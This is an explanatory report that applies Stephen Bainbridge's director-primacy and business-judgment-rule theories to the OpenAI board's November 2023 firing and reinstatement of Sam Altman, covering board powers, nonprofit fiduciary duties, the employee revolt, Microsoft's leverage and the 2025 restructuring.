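# Stephen Bainbridge's blog commentary on OpenAI's firing and reinstatement of Sam Altman in November 2023

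## Who Bainbridge is and how he thinks companies should be governed

Stephen Bainbridge is a professor of corporate law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a veteran law blogger. He is best known for director primacy, the theory that final authority in a corporation belongs to its board of directors rather than its shareholders or managers. The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used that authority in November 2023 when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days. Bainbridge's long defense of board authority makes his commentary on the episode especially relevant.

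Searches found neither the text nor the title of anything Bainbridge wrote about OpenAI in November 2023, so this report cannot give a dated list of posts, and his verdict on the board remains unknown. Any such posts are most likely on ProfessorBainbridge.com, which UCLA School of Law's *Stephen M. Bainbridge* now describes as his former blog. He has since moved to Bainbridge on Corporations, on Substack. Reletter's directory entry, *Bainbridge on Corporations*, includes a retrospective in which he called 2025 his first year there, and it marks some posts as paid. The sections below apply the general theory from his books and articles to OpenAI, but the applications are not his.

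On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. By the next morning, O'Brien (2023) had reported Brockman's protest in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, stood in as chief executive until 19 November, followed by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, until 21 November. Late on 21 November, with most of the staff threatening to leave for Microsoft, the board agreed in principle to take Altman back.

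Bainbridge's expertise in business corporations is relevant even though the board that fired Altman governed a charity, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, applies much the same law to both kinds of board. As Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) points out, the state's corporation statute applies to nonprofit corporations largely as it does to commercial ones, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) the Delaware Supreme Court measured nonprofit directors' duties by standards from for-profit cases.

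Bainbridge has taught at UCLA since 1997 and has written 20 books and more than 100 law review articles. UCLA School of Law reports that he ranked third by citations among law professors in corporate and securities law for 2013–2017 and for 2016–2020, and fourth among corporate scholars for 2019–2023. Delaware's judges also cite him often, according to *Our Annual Review of Key Delaware Corporate and Commercial Decisions* (2023). His blog reached a wider public. In 2006 he returned from a break with three blogs, on business law, wine and culture, and *Bainbridge is Back* (2006) welcomed his return. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, named ProfessorBainbridge.com one of its top 100 law blogs in five of the next six years.

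### Director primacy

Bainbridge developed the theory in a series of articles in the early 2000s. It starts from the problem of how a large company can make decisions when thousands of people have a stake in it. He draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's distinction between consensus and authority. A group can decide by consensus if its members know roughly the same things and want roughly the same outcome, as the partners in a small firm may. Otherwise it does better with authority, in which one central body collects the information and makes decisions that bind everyone.

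Shareholders in a big public company fail both tests for consensus. Most know little about the business and have little reason to learn more, because one holder's vote hardly ever changes a result. Their interests also differ: a pension fund may want steady growth over thirty years, while a hedge fund wants a sale by the spring. Employees and lenders would bring still more disagreement, so the company needs a central decision-maker.

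That argument gives no reason to prefer a board to a single powerful boss. Bainbridge addresses that choice in *Why a Board?* (2002), drawing on experiments with small groups. Groups tend to beat their average member at weighing evidence and judging options, because members pool what they know and catch one another's mistakes. Much of a board's work, including choosing a chief executive, requires this kind of judgment. He also argues that a hierarchy, in which each manager watches the layer below, leaves nobody to watch the person at the top. A committee of equals can do that, and its members can also watch each other. He grants that groups have failings, such as groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group stop voicing doubts.

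The most distinctive part of the theory concerns accountability. Bainbridge doesn't deny that somebody should be able to hold directors to account, since they can be lazy, mistaken or crooked. But he follows Arrow in holding that more accountability means less authority. If shareholders or judges can overrule any decision the board makes, they become the real decision-makers, and the company loses the advantage of a central one. Bainbridge presumes in favour of authority and wants a good reason for each exception. He therefore opposed a proposal by Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School to give shareholders power to initiate changes in the basic rules of their companies.

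The theory is well supported as an account of formal legal power. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by another author, gives as its first lesson that the board, not the chief executive, is legally responsible for running the business. It is less certain that findings about laboratory groups apply to real boards, because directors usually work part-time and depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company. Bainbridge takes this problem seriously, and in *Outsourcing the Board* (2018) he and M. Todd Henderson proposed letting companies hire professional firms to do the directors' job. He can therefore defend the board as an institution while holding a fairly low opinion of how actual boards perform.

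### The business judgment rule

If judicial review weakens directors' authority, judges should use it sparingly. The business judgment rule is the courts' practice of not second-guessing directors' decisions made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Some lawyers read the rule as a lenient standard of liability, under which the court reviews the decision and holds directors responsible only if it was extremely bad. Bainbridge rejected that reading in *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine* (2004). He argued that the court should check whether the rule's conditions are met and, if they are, should not judge the quality of the decision.

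Bainbridge accepts the usual defences of the rule, that judges aren't business experts and that any failed gamble looks foolish in hindsight, but thinks they fall short, since judges aren't surgeons either and still hear malpractice cases. A better argument is that shareholders who spread their money over many companies want each board to take promising risks, and directors who might have to pay for every failure would take too few. The more basic issue is the trade-off from director primacy, because a judge who decides whether a strategy was sensible has taken over part of the board's job.

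Bainbridge's favourite illustrations come from old cases. *The Profit Motive* (Bainbridge, 2023) devotes a chapter to *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 Illinois decision about the Chicago Cubs baseball team. The Cubs were losing money, and they were the only major league team without lights for night games at home. A minority shareholder sued, alleging that Philip Wrigley, the controlling owner, refused to install lights because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood around the stadium. The court dismissed the suit without deciding whether Wrigley was right. It saw no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and it could imagine a business reason for the policy, since a declining neighbourhood might in time hurt attendance and the value of the property.

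The rule protects directors only against lawsuits. Investors can still sell or refuse to put in new money, and employees can still resign, even when the directors have been scrupulous.

### The Profit Motive and its critics

Director primacy does not specify what directors should use their power for. Bainbridge supports shareholder value maximization, the view that directors should run a business corporation to increase its value to shareholders. *The Profit Motive* states the goal as "to sustainably maximize shareholder value over the long term" and argues that the law does and should require it. Bainbridge wrote the book in response to the Business Roundtable, an association of about 200 chief executives of large American companies. From 1997, the Roundtable's official position was that directors' paramount duty was to shareholders. In August 2019, it instead announced a commitment to customers,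 employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, a broader view known as stakeholder capitalism.

His legal case relies on *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, saying that the company had made enough money and that he wanted to spread its benefits to workers and buyers. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued and won a dividend of about $19 million, on the principle that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But the court declined to stop Ford from building a huge new plant on the River Rouge, reasoning that judges were not business experts. Bainbridge stresses that Ford declined to make a business case for his policies. He also argues from the structure of corporate law: only shareholders elect directors, and the means of enforcing directors'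 fiduciary duties (their legal duties of care and loyalty) serve the corporation and its shareholders. He contends that legislators would have to rewrite most of corporate law to make stakeholder capitalism the rule.

The late Lynn Stout, a law professor and once his colleague, called all this a myth. Her side has a strong point, because if courts won't second-guess directors, a board that favors its workers over its shareholders can usually cite a long-term business reason and escape liability. Bainbridge replies that the goal and the discretion are both fundamental to corporate law and don't conflict, because directors may choose the means but not the end. His reply is coherent and fits *Dodge*, but it concedes much of her side's point, since in practice courts enforce the duty mainly against directors who, like Ford, announce that they are pursuing something else.

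The more serious objection is about harm to outsiders, and Bainbridge sets it out with some care. It begins with limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe the company's debts. He imagines a corporation that borrows $2,000 from a bank and can choose between two investments. Investment A has a 10% chance of returning $3,000, an 80% chance of $2,000 and a 10% chance of $1,000. Investment B has a 20% chance of $5,000, a 60% chance of $2,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. Leaving interest aside, his figures imply the following split:

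| | Expected return | Bank's expected share | Shareholders' expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment A | $2,000 | $1,900 | $100 |
| Investment B | $2,200 | $1,600 | $600 |

Investment B is worth $200 more in total, but shareholders gain $500 and the bank loses $300. A board working for shareholders will pick B and leave much of the risk with the bank. A bank can at least charge for that risk in advance, unlike people who live downstream of a factory. Bainbridge recalls from his childhood the stench of the Nashua River in Massachusetts, where textile and paper mills dumped their waste. Critics ask whether directors who must maximize value for shareholders will cause more harm of this kind.

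He admits that companies will always push some costs onto others, but argues that stakeholder capitalism is a poor remedy. Workers and lenders can protect themselves by contract in ways that shareholders can't, and general legislation can protect the public. In his summary of *The Profit Motive*, Bainbridge adds that nobody has a workable measure for weighing a supplier's interests against a town's or an employee's, and that no manager could balance all of them at once. A director who answers to many groups can also justify nearly anything by pointing to one of them, and dishonest directors could use stakeholders as "a cloak for actions taken to advance their own selfish interests".

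The argument about measurement is the stronger part of this reply. The appeal to legislation works only if legislators understand a danger and act in time. Founders of AI companies have also doubted that ordinary profit-seeking would be safe in their field. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure for profit. Bainbridge's critics see this as a reason to let boards serve more than shareholders. His argument would lead one to ask how anyone could tell whether such a board was doing its job.

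### How the two theories fit together

Director primacy holds that the board should make a company's decisions, and shareholder value maximization holds that it should make them for the shareholders' benefit. Bainbridge paired the two, as means and ends, in the title of his 2003 article *Director Primacy: The Means and Ends of Corporate Governance*. He argues that shareholders themselves would choose to give the board control, even though the company is run for their benefit, because they can expect larger profits if a well-informed board makes the decisions than if thousands of scattered investors try to.

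The goal of maximizing shareholder value also makes the board's discretion tolerable. Courts rarely review a board's decisions and shareholders rarely overrule them, but a single aim gives outsiders a standard for judging the directors. Without that aim, directors would be just as free, and they might serve themselves or drift. OpenAI's nonprofit parent came close to this. Its board had broad power over the company and no shareholders to answer to, and Fortune (2023) quoted the charter's statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Director primacy carries over to such a board fairly easily, but shareholder value maximization does not. Humanity had no vote with which to remove the directors and no share price by which to judge them.

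## The board's power to fire Altman and the duties it owed

The directors who fired Altman ran a charity that controlled the business behind ChatGPT. According to the Daily Journal, the charity, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a management entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the capped-profit company. Investors bought stakes only in the capped-profit company. Those stakes gave them a claim on profits up to a contractual limit, but no vote on who sat on the charity's board. Microsoft invested $13 billion on these terms without getting a board seat.

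Charity law gave OpenAI a reason to keep its nonprofit board in control. A charity that does most of its work through a venture with private investors can lose its tax exemption if the investors take control. Benjamin Leff, a law professor writing in ProMarket, therefore saw the firing as evidence that the structure was legally sound, since a board that could oust Altman against Microsoft's wishes was in charge. Microsoft had also praised the arrangement. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* recounts that on 10 November, a week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the audience at a Paris conference whether they would rather trust technology from a nonprofit or from a company under one person's complete control, a criticism of Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

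### The vote

The board had six members. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists three employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever sided with the outsiders, making four votes for removal. *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance* (Trautman and Foster, 2025) attributes the firing to the three independent directors alone, but three would probably not have been enough, because under Delaware's default rule a board can act only when a majority of its members take part.

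The four directors did not need proof of misconduct to fire Altman. A Delaware board may remove an officer without cause unless its own rules prohibit it, though it may still have obligations to him under an employment contract. OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to the review's summary, which Fortune (2024) reported, the directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board may remove an officer even when it is not required to.

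The board's position is weaker on notice. In a post on 20 November, which Fortune (2023) reprinted, the investor Vinod Khosla asked whether the board meeting was legal and whether the directors had given proper notice of it. He had some reason to ask, because Brockman, the board's chairman, was not part of the meeting, as Fan and Nguyen note. Delaware directors may dismiss a chief executive at a regular meeting without advance warning. The state's Supreme Court accepted this in *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), where the ousted chief executive was also the controlling shareholder. A special meeting normally requires notice to every director, and if some were not notified, a vote taken there can be void. Much depends on the corporation's bylaws, which can change these defaults.

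Anyone with a stake in such a dispute can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to settle it under Section 225 of the state's corporation statute. JD Supra's *Bait-and-Switch Board Meetings?* describes a case in which three directors voted out two officers, who argued that the meeting notice was inequitable. The article's title summarizes the court's response as "Not So Fast". Altman's quick return left little reason to bring such a case over OpenAI. Even a successful challenge might have gained him only a few days, since the same four directors could have given proper notice and voted again.

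*Professor Bainbridge on Board Meetings via Electronic Communication* (Pileggi, 2024) summarizes a blog post in which Bainbridge concluded that directors can't hold a meeting entirely by text message, because Section 141(i) of the statute requires all participants to be able to hear each other. Pileggi presents this as a general point of Delaware law. Under that rule, OpenAI's directors could have voted on a video call but not in a group chat.

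### The board's reasons

In its 17 November announcement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman*, the board said it had judged Altman's candour after a "deliberative review process" but gave no example. Three days later, Fortune (2023) still had no verified explanation for the firing, and management had told staff only that malfeasance was not the reason. When Emmett Shear took over as interim chief executive, he said the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

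Details came out slowly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates the vote to 16 November and reports that directors had been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would see none of its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Mira Murati had shared doubts about his leadership with directors, and she, Toner and Sutskever began documenting his actions. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner added that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that he had tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper.

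The fund is the most persuasive of these examples because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation. It also mattered to the board's make-up, because OpenAI required a majority of independent directors and defined independence as holding no equity in OpenAI. An executive with large interests elsewhere could meet that definition.

Any company's board might cite a lack of candour as a reason to fire its chief executive. The lawyers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argue that directors must monitor a chief executive however valuable he is, and that serious doubts about his honesty with them could justify dismissal. Their argument does not depend on OpenAI being a charity or on AI being dangerous. It assumes that the doubts were serious, and the public has seen only part of the evidence.

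### What the directors owed, and to whom

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the charity and its purposes should have been "the star of the show" in coverage of the firing, since the whole group of companies existed to serve them. Most coverage treated the firing as a story about Altman. The three also write that the legal protection of the charity's purposes depends on how the directors carry out their fiduciary duties.

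The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. For a nonprofit, lawyers often add a duty of obedience to the organization's purpose, as Mark Franco of Rimon Law does in discussing OpenAI. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a dispute over a family's charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court applied corporate standards to nonprofit directors instead of the stricter ones that bind trustees. It also held that because a charity exists for a limited purpose, the people who control it have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.

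OpenAI's articles of incorporation stated its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from opponents of a later plan to restructure OpenAI, quotes that purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not to advance anyone's private gain. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) The charter's line about a fiduciary duty to humanity adds little to this for the charity's directors, because humanity can't sue and a judge would start from the purpose in the articles.

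The promise had more force in the commercial company, lower in OpenAI's corporate structure. Delaware lets the members of a limited liability company change its managers' duties by contract. OpenAI did so, and a follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain points out that the company's operating agreement put the charitable mission above all else. Investors were bound by the mission because they had agreed to it.

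According to the staff's protest letter, the directors told executives that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Foley & Lardner doubts that the law lets a board put humanity first to the exclusion of the commercial company's investors and employees. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog partly disagrees, arguing that directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its mission, even a vague one, but must be disciplined about serving it.

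The second view fits *Oberly* better, but the case also suggests a stronger objection than the one about investors. The commercial company was the charity's most valuable asset, and the charity's directors had a duty to protect its assets as well as its goals. They could defend wrecking the company if keeping it intact posed a greater threat to the mission, for example because the company was about to release something dangerous. A chief executive's lack of candour alone would be a weak justification.

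### Two firings compared

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation also has six directors, and four of them vote to fire the chief executive, giving the same reason as OpenAI's board.

| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | OpenAI in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the directors? | Shareholders | The directors themselves; in a serious case, a court or attorney general can force changes |
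| Who can sue over the directors' judgment? | Shareholders, on the corporation's behalf | Chiefly a state attorney general |
| What purpose binds the board? | The corporation's success for its shareholders | Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity |

Shareholders of an ordinary company who sued over a chief executive's firing would probably lose because of the business judgment rule. Their real remedy is to elect different directors. They also have a say over the chief executive's board seat, if he has one, because Delaware directors can dismiss an officer but normally can't remove a fellow director. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, chose their own colleagues, and they removed Altman as chief executive and as a director at the same time.

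OpenAI's investors had no such vote and were unlikely to win in court. They had invested in a subsidiary whose founding terms, as quoted by Foley & Lardner, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison (2023) quoted on 20 November, imagined the board paying investors their capped return and sending them away while they "wailed and gnashed their teeth". In his scenario, the investors had agreed to this and had no legal recourse.

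The joke overstates the point slightly, because Delaware doesn't let a company contract out of the basic obligation to deal in good faith. An investor with evidence of bad faith might therefore have had a claim. Godoy (2023) reported in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* that some investors were considering a lawsuit. But firing a chief executive, even when it is costly, is not bad faith in itself. A claim would have needed something worse, such as directors using the mission as a pretext.

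Alexander Reid (2023), a partner at the law firm BakerHostetler, said that only judges or state attorneys general could force the board to step down or change. Attorneys general sometimes act. Reuters gave the example of the trust that controls Hershey, which agreed in 2016 to replace some board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged its spending. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, named the IRS as another check. He acknowledged that scholars consider enforcement against nonprofits severely lacking, but thought that most nonprofits police themselves for fear that a scandal will put off donors. That fear can't have influenced OpenAI much, since by 2023 it needed investors far more than donors.

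### A poor process and the question of legal advice

Even if the board had the power to fire Altman, it may have used that power badly. Mass Law Blog's *OpenAI Board Should Have Consulted ChatGPT Before Firing Sam Altman* (2023), published on 21 November, when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, called the episode a model of how not to fire a chief executive. Foley & Lardner published a more detailed criticism in January 2024. It said the directors had surprised everyone, told Microsoft only minutes before the public, shown no plan for the reaction and apparently ignored a pending share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. The firm thought these facts raised doubts about whether the directors had met their duty of care.

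The directors seem to have known a good deal about Altman, after weeks of collecting examples of his conduct, but much less about what would happen once he was gone. WilmerHale concluded that they had not realized the firing would destabilize the company, and that they had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. Toner argued in 2024 that any warning would have let Altman undermine the board before it could act. That explains why the directors kept the plan from him, but not why they had so little ready to tell staff and investors afterwards.

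Conflict of interest looks like less of a problem. Foley & Lardner found no sign that any director stood to gain personally, but allowed that some might have acted mainly to keep their seats. Toner says Altman was trying to remove her, which gives that suspicion some support. The motive fits the other directors less well, and Toner had only one of the four votes.

In early 2024 outsiders could not tell whether the board had consulted anyone before acting. Part of the answer came in 2026, from witness testimony alleging that the board had followed bad legal advice when it fired Altman. The testimony was given in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who had given about $38 million, alleged a breach of charitable trust, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reported that outside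 experts thought poor governance was the more likely explanation.

The accusation would help the directors in one respect, because Delaware law protects board members who rely in good faith on advisers they chose with reasonable care. Following a lawyer's mistaken advice is therefore much safer than taking none. But a lawyer can confirm that four votes are enough without knowing whether the staff will accept the result. The directors had to judge the staff's reaction themselves, and the experts' explanation fits that judgment better.

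### The case against self-appointed guardians

A more basic criticism is that nobody should have given these directors such power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call them "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and may override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money and investors will get their way. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. They describe guardians as "agents without principals", since investors can't replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for a benefit to humanity that nobody can measure.

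Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a self-perpetuating board with power to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the board's chair, over Unilever's objections, announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The board had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

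They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The firing nearly destroyed the company. Altman came back, all but one of the other directors left, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually went to ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

The incentive argument is strong, and it resembles Bainbridge's complaint that directors who serve many interests can justify almost anything. The historical argument is weaker, since it rests on two companies and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's investors were badly frightened but kept their money, and plans for the share sale soon resumed. Fried and Reiter also suggest that the directors acted at least partly because they thought the safety mission demanded it, but the board cited a lack of candour, and Shear denied that a specific safety dispute was the reason. If the board's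 account is right, this was partly an ordinary dismissal that went wrong, and directors elected by investors might have made the same mistake.

Fried and Reiter are more favourable to Anthropic's version, in which a supermajority of stockholders can dismiss the guardians. They concede that guardians whom investors can fire are less able to protect the public from those investors. OpenAI's investors had no such power in 2023, and anyone who wanted the directors to back down had to put pressure on them by other means.

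## How employees and Microsoft reversed the decision

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board and little prospect of winning in court, but it supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and it could offer the staff jobs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the firing one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune. Over the weekend he joined talks about bringing Altman back. Those talks failed, and before US markets opened on Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab inside Microsoft. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

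Microsoft's offer made it practical for the staff to resign together. On Friday, employees angry about the firing could stay or look for work alone, but by Monday they could follow Altman and most of their colleagues to Microsoft and continue much the same research.

In a letter that circulated that day, employees told the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, drawing on WIRED, put the number of signers at 490. The Week's *OpenAI* later put it at more than 730 of 770 employees, or about 95%. Sutskever also signed, only days after voting to fire Altman. The three outside directors could still outvote him, but they had lost their only ally on the board who worked at OpenAI and might have defended the decision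 to the staff.

Employees also had money at stake, because they held equity in the commercial company and were about to sell some of it in the share sale. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law, reports that outside investors were backing out of buying employees' equity and considering marking its value down to zero. A sale closed in February 2024 at what the chapter says was an $80 billion valuation, which is about 2.8 times the $29 billion valuation of the year before.

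Nobody knows how many of the signers would have left. Signing carried little risk, particularly once most colleagues had signed, but a mass departure might have wiped out the equity that many of them wanted to protect. The directors might have kept a fair part of the staff if they had been willing to wait, but they could find out only by risking the company.

### What the directors would have kept

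The directors would have kept full legal control of OpenAI even if the staff had walked out. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, a business analysis written during the crisis, called ChatGPT the company's trump card because it was becoming an enormous consumer product. The directors' other assets were less useful without Microsoft or the staff.

| | What the board would have kept | What it would have lacked |
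|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The product and its users | Most of the people who ran and improved it |
| Existing models and research | Ownership | Exclusive use, because Microsoft had a perpetual licence |
| Computing power | Its arrangement with Microsoft | Independence from Microsoft |
| Any future AGI | The right to withhold it from investors | The researchers who might build it |

Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft would have had reasons not to do that, since its investment and many of its products depended on OpenAI. Still, the directors would have been bargaining with a supplier that had just hired their engineers.

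Microsoft's offer also weakened the mission-based case for holding out. The directors had argued that even destroying the company could serve the mission, but that depended on the dangerous work stopping too. By Monday, the same people would more likely continue the work at Microsoft, under an ordinary corporate board with no charity above it. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to settle.

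### The settlement

The agreement in principle replaced most of the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Within a week, MacLellan (2023) criticized the line-up in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. The old directors lost on the main issue, Altman's dismissal, but they kept one of their own on the board, kept Altman off it, and got a law firm to examine what had happened.

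Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* that Microsoft gained a board observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. Nadella had told Bloomberg during the crisis that "surprises are bad," and an observer would make another one less likely. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024.

On 30 November, Taylor (2023) wrote that the board would focus on stabilizing the company, finding more directors and improving its governance procedures. He intended to step away afterward, but he was still chair in 2025. The WilmerHale review, which ended in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that Altman would rejoin the board. Three new directors joined at the same time. One was Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had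 run the Gates Foundation, according to the announcement that the blogger thezvi reproduced.

If the review correctly found that the dispute was about trust, the staff and Microsoft did not overrule a decision about a dangerous product. Outsiders have to take much of this on faith, however, because the new board commissioned the review and OpenAI published only a summary.

### Was Microsoft's part lawful?

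Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging among other things that changing the board under pressure from Microsoft had destroyed the checks protecting the charity's mission. Leff examined that allegation under federal nonprofit law, where the answer depends on two rules with similar names.

Private inurement occurs when insiders, people with influence over a charity, use it to enrich themselves improperly. Altman was an insider because he was chief executive and a director. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can penalize the insider and any directors who knowingly approved the payment, and it can revoke the charity's tax exemption. Private benefit is an excessive gain to an outsider. The IRS can respond to it only by revoking the exemption, and only if the gain is substantial. Leff classifies Microsoft as an outsider because it did not formally control the venture. Its profits therefore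 could not count as inurement, however large.

In a joint venture like OpenAI's, the IRS judges private benefit largely by whether the charity controls the venture. This approach grew out of hospital deals in the 1990s. Most members of OpenAI's new board, like most members of the old one, would have no financial stake. On Leff's analysis, OpenAI should therefore still pass the control test, even if Musk was right that Altman had picked the new directors.

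Leff acknowledges that the independent directors reversed themselves almost at once and then resigned, which may mean that the IRS pays too much attention to who sits on the board and too little to who has power over it. Or the directors may simply have changed their minds. He still defends the current rules, though he thinks the IRS or a state attorney general might reasonably look into inurement.

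His legal conclusion seems right. A supplier that threatens to take its business elsewhere, or hires its customer's staff, is using bargaining power, and it would be strange if the law treated it as the customer's controller for that alone. His optimism about the model is less convincing, because he relies on disinterested directors to protect a charity's mission, and OpenAI's disinterested directors could not sustain their most important decision for a week.

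### Discipline or amoral drift

One can see the reversal as a useful correction. An article in ProMarket raises the question of who will make sure that a board keeps to its mission when an AI company shields it from investors. At OpenAI, the employees took on that role. They knew the business, had worked with Altman, and had heard no convincing reason for firing him.

But employees with equity are an unreliable check, because they have much more reason to rebel when a board endangers the company's value than when it approves a profitable but unsafe product. Fortune (2023) reported that on 19 November, before Altman's return, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought it would be a bad sign if the board could be overpowered so easily, whatever its reasons.

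The *Harvard Law Review* chapter discusses this worry using the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's concept of "amoral drift", a company's gradual abandonment of its social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting more. Each small shareholder might prefer a clean company but sells, knowing that one decision won't affect the result. Directors who want to keep control have to choose the dirty strategy themselves before a bidder arrives.

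No outsider could buy control of OpenAI in this way, so the chapter offers a different mechanism. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and major suppliers who hold large equity stakes. Employees who earn only a salary usually want a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and others get most of the gains if it succeeds. Employees with equity share in those gains, so they have more reason to favor risk, much like the shareholders in Bainbridge's example of the two investments. OpenAI had taken power away from its investors but had given the people it most needed the same incentives as investors.

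Startups can't easily avoid this, because they seldom have enough cash to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers in full. The chapter considers awarding shares only when a company meets safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and some dangers may appear only long after the shares have vested. A company could also pay people in cash raised from bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social promises, but few investors would buy such bonds on the scale AI requires.

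This explains convincingly who had power at OpenAI, but it is more doubtful as an account of the firing itself, and the chapter is openly speculative. Drift implies that profit overrode the mission, but WilmerHale found that the board had not fired Altman over safety. The employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty, financial interest or exasperation with the board, so their signatures don't reveal their motive. An explanation based mainly on money also fits Sutskever poorly, since the planned share sale had not stopped him from voting to fire Altman. Better evidence of drift came a year later, when OpenAI tried to free its business from the charity's control.

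### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that change in May 2025, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing the plan, and in October the attorneys general let a revised version proceed.

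Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft received about 27%. Only the foundation can appoint the corporation's directors. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the foundation's power to remove them as exclusive too, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain describes it as non-exclusive. If investors can also remove directors, they could get rid of a board they dislike in another crisis, though the foundation would choose its replacement.

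Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers another concession the most important of the 20 that the attorneys general obtained. When the corporation's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed profit against safety with little fear of being sued.

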